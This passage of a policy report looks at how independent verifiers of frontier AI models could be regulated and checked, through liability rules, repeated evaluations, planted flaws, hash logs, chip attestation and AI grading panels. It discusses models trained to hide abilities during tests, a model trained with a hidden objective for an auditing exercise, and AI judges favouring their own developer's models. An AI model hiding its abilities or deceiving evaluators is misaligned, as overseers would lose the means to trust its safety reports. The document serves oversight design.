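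This rule makes dishonesty riskier because nobody would have to prove that the IVO knew about the fault. In the earlier rare-disaster example, an evaluator with ten clients that stayed silent had a 2.5% chance of exposure. If it lost its licence whenever harm occurred, that risk would rise to 5%, still below the 10% needed to make honesty more profitable. If the government also repeated one assessment in five and always found the fault, the risk would reach 24%. For an evaluator with only three clients, the government would have to repeat about three assessments in ten to make honesty more profitable.

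The rule could also punish an IVO for correcting itself. An IVO must report within seven days if it discovers that an earlier finding of safety is no longer valid. But if it should have noticed the problem the first time, its report could become the evidence for revoking its licence. A milder penalty for mistakes that an IVO reports promptly would give it less reason to ignore them.

IVOs would also have a reason to be cautious and list every conceivable weakness, because doing so would help protect their licences. Long lists could hide the important weaknesses, and the government would then need its own experts to tell serious warnings from defensive ones.

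The bill leaves most conflict-of-interest rules to regulations, which the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write. These regulations must require IVOs to report their funding and examine their own staff's ties to the industry. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. Its review might reveal that most IVOs depended on two or three labs, which inspecting a single report would not. The GAO could only recommend changes, so Congress would have to act on them.

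### Europe's notified bodies

The EU's AI Act gives notified bodies a limited role. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as sorting job applications, developers can assess their own systems. Some biometric systems need a notified body, especially where the developer has not followed official technical standards. AI built into products such as medical devices goes through the existing checks for those products.

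Notified bodies face broader independence rules than those in the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, because they must also be independent of the developer's competitors. They may not sell advice that could compromise their judgement. When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution, a public authority acts as the notified body.

The rules on designating notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but most of these bodies' AI work is still to come. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the main duties for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The delay gives notified bodies time to hire experts but also leaves the system untested for longer.

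By contrast, the European Commission directly supervises the developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2026 it has had the power to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission therefore chooses the verifier, which neither the US laws nor the accord provides for.

### The implants that TÜV Rheinland did not test

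The best-known lawsuits against a notified body concern breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP filled many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP implants. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, and a court later sent PIP's founder to prison.

TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, had approved PIP's quality system, as EU law required. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never examined the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants. PIP hid the industrial silicone from the inspectors.

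Women who had received the implants sued TÜV Rheinland, which argued that it had done what the law required and that PIP had deceived it too. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but that they had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages.

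National courts took years to decide whether notified bodies could be held liable. A French appeal court cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but France's highest court overturned that decision in 2018, and a Paris appeal court found the company negligent in 2021. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2020 that notified bodies could in principle be liable to patients, and sent the case back to a lower court.

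EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical device makers at least once every five years. Neither California's laws nor the FRONTIER Act requires unannounced checks of AI developers. An Illinois auditor could also do what TÜV Rheinland did and confirm that a company followed its procedures without testing what it made.

### Should verifiers be immune?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the women's lawsuits would almost certainly have failed. A licensed IVO would be immune from all claims for loss when a catastrophic risk from a model it assessed materialized, except claims for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a US law that protects suppliers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. That definition requires an intentional act with a wrongful purpose, done knowingly without justification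 and in disregard of a known or obvious risk that harm would very probably outweigh any benefit. The carelessness that the Paris court found would not meet it.

Even a victim of deliberate misconduct would face obstacles. The evidence would have to be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than in most civil cases. The victim could not demand the IVO's internal documents until the IVO had had a chance to seek dismissal and the judge had ruled on any such request. An IVO that had followed the government's rules could not be found to have committed willful misconduct. Someone who lost only property could not sue the IVO, even if it had lied.

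The case for immunity is serious. A catastrophe could cause billions of dollars in damage, far more than a nonprofit like METR could pay, and many insurers do not want to cover AI. Without protection, the most capable evaluators might refuse the work, and those that accepted it might write reports too cautious to be useful. After a disaster, a jury might treat an honest mistake as negligence. Victims could still sue the developer, which has more money and more control over the model.

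Liability would also do little to deter carelessness about very rare disasters. Suppose an IVO can save $500,000 by skipping some tests, and skipping them raises the chance of a catastrophe by one in a thousand. Skipping the tests would be profitable unless the IVO expected to owe more than $500 million in damages after a catastrophe. An IVO worth $10 million can't lose more than $10 million, so a larger judgment would not change its decision.

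The case against immunity depends more on what lawsuits reveal and who can bring them than on the size of the damages. Lawsuits force companies to hand over documents, which can reveal failures that a regulator missed or preferred not to investigate. They also let victims act when the government does not. Under the bill, the fines for breaking the IVO rules apply to developers, so a careless IVO's main risk would be losing its licence, and an official who had approved that licence might be slow to admit the mistake.

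Immunity also weakens the argument for insurance, because an insurer has nothing to cover if the IVO cannot be liable. An insurer that had to pay for an IVO's negligence would want to examine its methods and could charge a careless one more before anything went wrong. Instead of granting immunity, legislators could cap an IVO's liability and require it to insure up to the cap. The EU's AI Act already requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state accepts responsibility, though it does not cap their liability. A $50 million cap, for example, would not compensate the victims of a catastrophe, but it would give someone other than the government a financial reason to check the verifier. It is uncertain whether insurers would offer such policies at a price evaluators could afford.

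### Measured against Gujarat

The Gujarat experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid, whether anyone repeated the measurements, and whether accurate auditors earned more.

None of the AI texts assigns verifiers at random or pays them a fixed fee from a central pool. The European Commission's power to appoint experts comes closest to random assignment, since it takes the choice away from the developer. Bans on pay that depends on results are useful, but they leave verifiers hoping to be hired again.

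A pool could build on an existing system. According to Levi and colleagues, Illinois can already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering SB 315. The legislature could extend that charge to cover the audits and let the state pay the auditors.

The FRONTIER Act would allow back-checks but not guarantee them. If six developers qualified as very large, their IVOs would produce at least 12 reports a year. Repeating one in five, as in Gujarat, would mean two or three repeats a year. Brundage and colleagues guess that their second level of assurance would cost at least $1 million. At that price, the repeats would cost about $2.4 million a year. By comparison, each of the six developers would have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years.

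None of these laws and agreements rewards verifiers for accuracy. The threat of losing a licence after a model fails comes closest, but it punishes only the errors that are discovered. Nobody has tested any of these rules in an experiment. Connecticut's pilot could provide some of the missing evidence if the state chose the verifiers for half of the participants at random and had a second team repeat a sample of the assessments in both halves.

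## Technical ways to check an AI verifier's work

The FRONTIER Act would let the US government order a repeat of a verifier's assessment. If the two results differed, officials would have to find out whether the verifier had made a mistake, the lab had changed the model, or the scores had varied by chance. Several technical methods can help, but each reduces the need to trust one party by requiring more trust in another.

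### Repeating an evaluation

To repeat a verifier's test, a second team needs the same version of the model, the exact prompts and settings, the full record of the model's answers, and the code that scored them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for reports on chemical and biological tests of AI models that covers most of these. The checklist also includes which safeguards were on, how many times the evaluator ran the test, and whether anyone compared an automatic grader with human ones. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer would show it to an independent body, which would vouch for it in the report.

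The model can be the hardest part of an evaluation to preserve. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested eight models through a commercial service, which withdrew four of them within ten weeks, so nobody can repeat the study as designed. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) warns that a developer might have one version tested and sell another. It suggests giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design, though someone would still have to check that the developer used the identifiers honestly.

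When a second team repeats a verifier's test, small differences in method can look like errors. In 2024, government institutes from the US, the UK and Singapore gave the same model the same school mathematics test and got scores that differed by more than five percentage points. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to how their software read the answers and the length of answer it allowed. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the other two. On a reading test, the teams chose different prompts and got scores from 73% to 83%. When the test measures a dangerous ability, a lower score from the second team does not refute the first team's result, because the second team may have written worse prompts.

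Tests of AI agents are even more sensitive to how they are set up. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, changed GPT-5's score on a coding test by up to 11%. Results on simpler tests are easier to reproduce. Epoch AI found no significant difference between its own scores and developers' scores for leading models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, but with so few questions, the comparison could have missed a difference of a few points.

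An AI agent's test score can vary between identical runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks in each of twelve set-ups. The best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Setting the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero did not eliminate the variation. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on a typical attempt but 52.9% at least once in five attempts. An attacker can also make several attempts, so an evaluator that tries each dangerous task only once may understate the danger.

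How much results vary between runs also depends on the scoring method. *HEPToolBench*, a test of how well models operate physics software, uses fixed code to score answers. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) found that 82.5% of pass or fail results stayed the same over five runs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran another test 23 times and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, partly because an AI judge wrote new marking criteria each time. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran only the judge, on identical answers. The total score moved by about a point, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. A regulator that used such a judge to regrade an honest evaluator's transcripts would therefore find many disagreements, and would need to know how often the judge's outcomes change between runs before suspecting the evaluator.

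Averaging several runs makes safety scores less noisy. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), the scores of models with their safeguards intact were typically 8.3 points away from a ten-run average after one run, but only 0.9 points away after nine. The second figure overstates the benefit, because the ten-run average included those same nine runs. Labs have made few promises about repeating evaluations in any form. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 10% for replication by third parties, because its framework never mentioned having evaluations repeated.

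### Secret tests with known answers

Unlike repeating the verification, a seeded test shows which of two disagreeing teams is right, because whoever planted the case knows the answer. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence mainly for the city's police, has tested its analysts with planted cases since 2015.

To test its drink-driving analysis, the forensic center's quality staff buy blood with a known alcohol concentration and put it in an ordinary police kit. They invent a suspect and send the kit through the police property room, with a request in the name of an officer who has agreed to this. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that staff had submitted 973 test cases of all kinds by the end of 2018. Analysts had completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily, but they recognised 51 as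 tests. In another 40, firearms examiners knew they were doing a blind check of a colleague's work. If the remaining 810 were a random sample of similar work, the center could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 0.4%. They were not all similar, since blood tests made up more than 40% of the completed cases and audio and video only four.

An AI evaluator could avoid errors by rarely reaching a conclusion, so a regulator should count inconclusive reports separately. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes 51 cases in which examiners never linked a bullet or cartridge to the wrong gun or wrongly ruled out the right one. But they answered "inconclusive" for 74% of the comparisons between different guns and 31% of those from the same gun. The center had made some comparisons difficult on purpose, and its standards allow an inconclusive answer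 when the marks are poor.

The center's staff had to learn to disguise the tests. Analysts spotted some because the handwriting was too neat for a police officer, and one firearms examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection. The center gives analysts a coffee shop gift card for identifying a test and fines them $1 for a wrong guess, then uses their reasons for suspecting a test to improve the disguise. In one case, staff had accidentally contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs. A regulator should therefore check its own planted case before penalising an evaluator for an unexpected answer.

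A version for AI evaluators could work like this:

1. A lab gives the regulator a copy of a model that is due for evaluation.
2. A separate team trains a harmless flaw into the copy. For example, the model might give full instructions for a fictional banned procedure, but only to users who claim to work for a particular supplier.
3. The regulator decides at random whether to send the evaluator the altered copy or the original.
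4. The evaluator reports its findings, and the regulator then reveals which copy it sent. If it was the altered one, the evaluator also tests the original.

Anthropic ran a less secret version of this kind of test in 2025. It trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to look for problems. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only question the model through an interface and did not find it. An evaluator may therefore miss a flaw because of limited access rather than a lack of skill.

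Tests with altered models would be too rare to measure an evaluator's skill quickly. If an evaluator misses one planted flaw in five, the regulator would need 11 tests for a 90% chance of seeing at least one miss. Houston aims to make 5% of cases tests, and at that rate an evaluator with 24 evaluations a year would take about nine years to complete 11 tests. Planting individual answers is faster. If graders miss 5% of dangerous answers, hiding 50 known dangerous answers among the real transcripts gives a 92% chance of exposing at least one miss. Both methods, like Rahman's scheme, depend on keeping the list of planted cases secret. The planted flaws must also resemble real ones, since an evaluator could catch every planted flaw and still miss the kind that occurs naturally.

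### Recording results before the lab sees them

Suppose an evaluator grades 600 of 10,000 answers (6%) as dangerous, and the legal limit is 5%. The lab objects to the draft report, and the evaluator changes 150 of those grades, lowering the figure to 4.5%. The changes may be justified, but readers of the final report would not know about them.

An evaluator could prevent this by committing to its raw results before showing the lab its draft. It would put every prompt, answer and grade in a file, add a long random number and publish the file's hash in a public log. The random number stops outsiders from guessing likely results and checking whether their hashes match. If the evaluator later changed any grades, it would log a second version with its reasons, and a regulator that held both files could compare them. With a hash tree, the evaluator could also prove that a single transcript belonged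 to the original file without revealing the rest.

The log would not stop an evaluator from inventing answers before publishing the hash, or from running a test five times and recording only the best result. Registering each run before it starts would make selective recording harder. The lab's servers also count the questions they receive, so an evaluator that sent 50,000 questions and logged 10,000 answers would have to explain the difference.

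The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, has a working group on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). In its design, which was meant for products such as software, a company signs a statement about a product and sends it to a log. The log's operator checks who signed the statement and whether it meets the log's entry rules, then adds it and returns a receipt that anyone can later verify. Microsoft has published an open-source implementation. An evaluator could register a safety report in the same way, but the receipt would prove only who signed the report and that the log had accepted it, not that the report was true.

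### Chips that sign reports about themselves

Hardware attestation could show that a lab is running the model that the evaluator tested. The chain of signatures works as follows:

1. The chip maker builds a secret key into each chip and signs a certificate for it with the company's own root key.
2. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software it loads, and that software can then hash the model.
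3. An outsider sends a fresh random number. The chip signs it together with the hashes, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The outsider checks the chip's signature against its certificate, the certificate against the maker's root key, and the hashes against those in the evaluator's records.

The outsider no longer has to take the lab's word for what is running, but must trust the chip maker to protect its root key, certify only genuine chips and build them without flaws that allow false reports.

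In 2025, academic researchers broke the hardware protections on server processors from Intel and AMD. They placed a small device between the processor and its memory, in some cases for less than $1,000, and extracted keys that let them sign false reports. One of the attacks, TEE.fail, also undermined attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed their products to resist physical attacks such as these. This is a serious limitation for AI verification because the lab being checked often has physical access to the machines. An evaluator could use a data centre that the lab does not control, or inspectors could seal the servers and check them at random times.

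Attestation also has a role in enforcing US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China and which smugglers try to evade. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that emerging cloud companies outside the US would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia gave no start date (Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026)).

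Nvidia's location verification software estimates where a chip is from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia planned to start with its Blackwell chips because they have better attestation features than older ones. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server's request, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster. Voltgrid News cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would be enough to distinguish Singapore from mainland China, but not to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

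The reply shows only where the signing key is. If someone extracted a chip's key, another machine in an approved city could answer while the chip ran elsewhere. Nvidia first described the software as an optional service and promised to publish the code of the program customers install. But that program sends its data to a portal Nvidia hosts, so outsiders also have to trust the part of the system that Nvidia runs. Nvidia sells the chips it would be tracking, which gives it a conflict of interest if too many turn up in the wrong place.

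Congress may make chip tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act would accept facility inspections, companies' own attestations or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet them. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. It is not yet law. A company's attestation would add little independent evidence, while random inspections could catch an extracted key that location signals would miss. Using both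 inspections and location signals would give the government a second check on Nvidia.

### Proving a calculation without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a calculation's result is correct without revealing its secret inputs. A lab could publish a kind of hash of its model's weights, then prove that the model with those weights gave a particular answer to a particular question. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the lab's hardware.

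The proof would not show that the answer was safe or that customers were using the same model. It might also expose the evaluator's secrets, because the lab normally has to see the test questions to compute the proof. Bucknall and colleagues argue that most arrangements for outside evaluation protect the developer's secrets better than the evaluator's, and an ordinary zero-knowledge proof has the same weakness.

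The main obstacle is cost. In 2024, "zkLLM: Zero Knowledge Proofs for Large Language Models" reported a system that could prove, in under 15 minutes, that one pass through a model with 13 billion weights was computed correctly. At 15 minutes each, proving 10,000 short answers would take 2,500 hours, or $5,000 if an hour on the necessary chip costs $2. If the cost grew in proportion to model size, proving the same number of answers from a model 100 times as large would cost about $500,000, and the long reasoning that current models write would add to that.

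Proving a random sample would be much cheaper. The lab would first commit to all 10,000 answers, and the regulator would then choose 114 for proof. As with regrading transcripts, the regulator would have about a 90% chance of catching a lab that had forged 2% of the answers. For the larger model, proving 114 short answers would cost about $5,700.

### AI models as graders

Evaluators increasingly use AI models to grade other models' answers, since people cannot read tens of thousands of transcripts. A grader may favour models from its own developer. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) measured how often models answered confidently without enough information to justify the answer. The measured rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 14% when it judged its own answers and 30% when models from other companies judged the same answers.

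After adjusting for some judges being more lenient than others, the study still found a gap of about 11 percentage points, but the uncertainty range for a related estimate included zero, so GPT-5.5 may not favour itself. The choice of judge still mattered, because GPT-5.5 fell from second best to near the bottom when its own judgement was left out. When the whole panel graded every model, removing any one judge did not change the ranking. A regulator could require a mixed panel and exclude judges made by the lab under evaluation. METR's investigation at OpenAI would not have met that requirement, since OpenAI's own models probably did most of the reading.

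A consistent AI judge can still be wrong. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), an AI judge agreed with itself 98.2% of the time when it judged the same case twice. But its errors were biased, and the direction of the bias changed with the set-up, such as the information in the prompt. A simple program that used no AI found all 11 cases in which an agent had committed to an action too early. Fixed code is therefore the better choice wherever the evaluator can define a mistake precisely.

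Human grading is the usual check on an AI judge. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI judges with human graders from several countries' institutes. The graders could see the AI judges' verdicts while grading, which may have increased agreement between them. A regulator should therefore have people grade a sample before they see the AI's verdicts.

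### Keeping the option to leave

These checks are of little use if a regulator cannot act when they reveal problems with a vendor. If the regulator holds a complete copy of its incident records in an open format that other software can read, switching to a rival costs less, and the existing vendor loses much of its price advantage.

Evaluators also need a common format. In the 2024 exercise, the three institutes used two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to learn how to make such tools work together. The forum proposal *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that auditors run both a company's preferred set-up and a standard one and publish both scores. A standard set-up would also let a new evaluator continue its predecessor's series of measurements.

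A regulator could also keep a second supplier ready to take over by giving it perhaps 20% of the work. Once a year, the second supplier could try to reproduce one of the main supplier's reports from the regulator's files. If it couldn't, the regulator would learn before an emergency that its records were incomplete. Two suppliers cost more than one, and they offer less protection if both use the same cloud service or AI grader. Holding everyone's transcripts also makes the regulator an attractive target for hackers, so it should encrypt them and keep the keys on a different system.

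### One evaluation with the methods combined

Suppose a regulator wants to check the claim that a new model cannot help build a pathogen. An evaluation could combine the methods in this order:

1. The regulator appoints the evaluator. The lab registers a hash of the model, and the evaluator registers its test plan.
2. The model runs in a data centre that the lab does not control, and the chips attest that its hash matches.
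3. The evaluator asks 10,000 questions. A panel of AI models from other developers grades the answers, and biologists grade a sample without seeing the panel's verdicts.
4. The evaluator logs a hash of the results and gives the regulator a copy before the lab sees anything.
5. The regulator rolls dice to choose 114 transcripts for a second team to regrade. That team also reruns 500 of the questions several times.
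6. After release, chips serving customers attest to the same hash. If the model changes, the report lapses until someone evaluates the new version.

In some randomly chosen evaluations, the regulator would first send the evaluator an altered copy of the model with a planted flaw. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw a verifier's accreditation. Such a body could hold the list of planted flaws and keep it secret from the lab and the evaluator's usual contacts at the regulator.

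The grading in this design has something like software independence, but the transcripts still come from the model under examination. Several parties could also cheat:

| Who | How they could cheat | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Train the model to hide an ability during tests, or use a more dangerous version internally | Training records, staff reports, trials with human volunteers |
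| Evaluator | Register a plan that is too easy | Outside biologists who review the plan; planted flaws |
| Chip maker or data centre staff | Sign a false report about which model is running | Random inspections; comparing customers' answers with logged ones |
| Second team | Copy the first team's grades | Known dangerous answers hidden in its sample |
| Regulator | Warn a favoured evaluator about a planted flaw, or ignore a bad result | A separate body that holds the list; the public log |

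Collusion is harder to catch than any of these acts alone. If the lab and the evaluator agree on an easy test before registering the plan, every hash, signature and grade can be genuine, and a second team following the same plan will get the same reassuring result.
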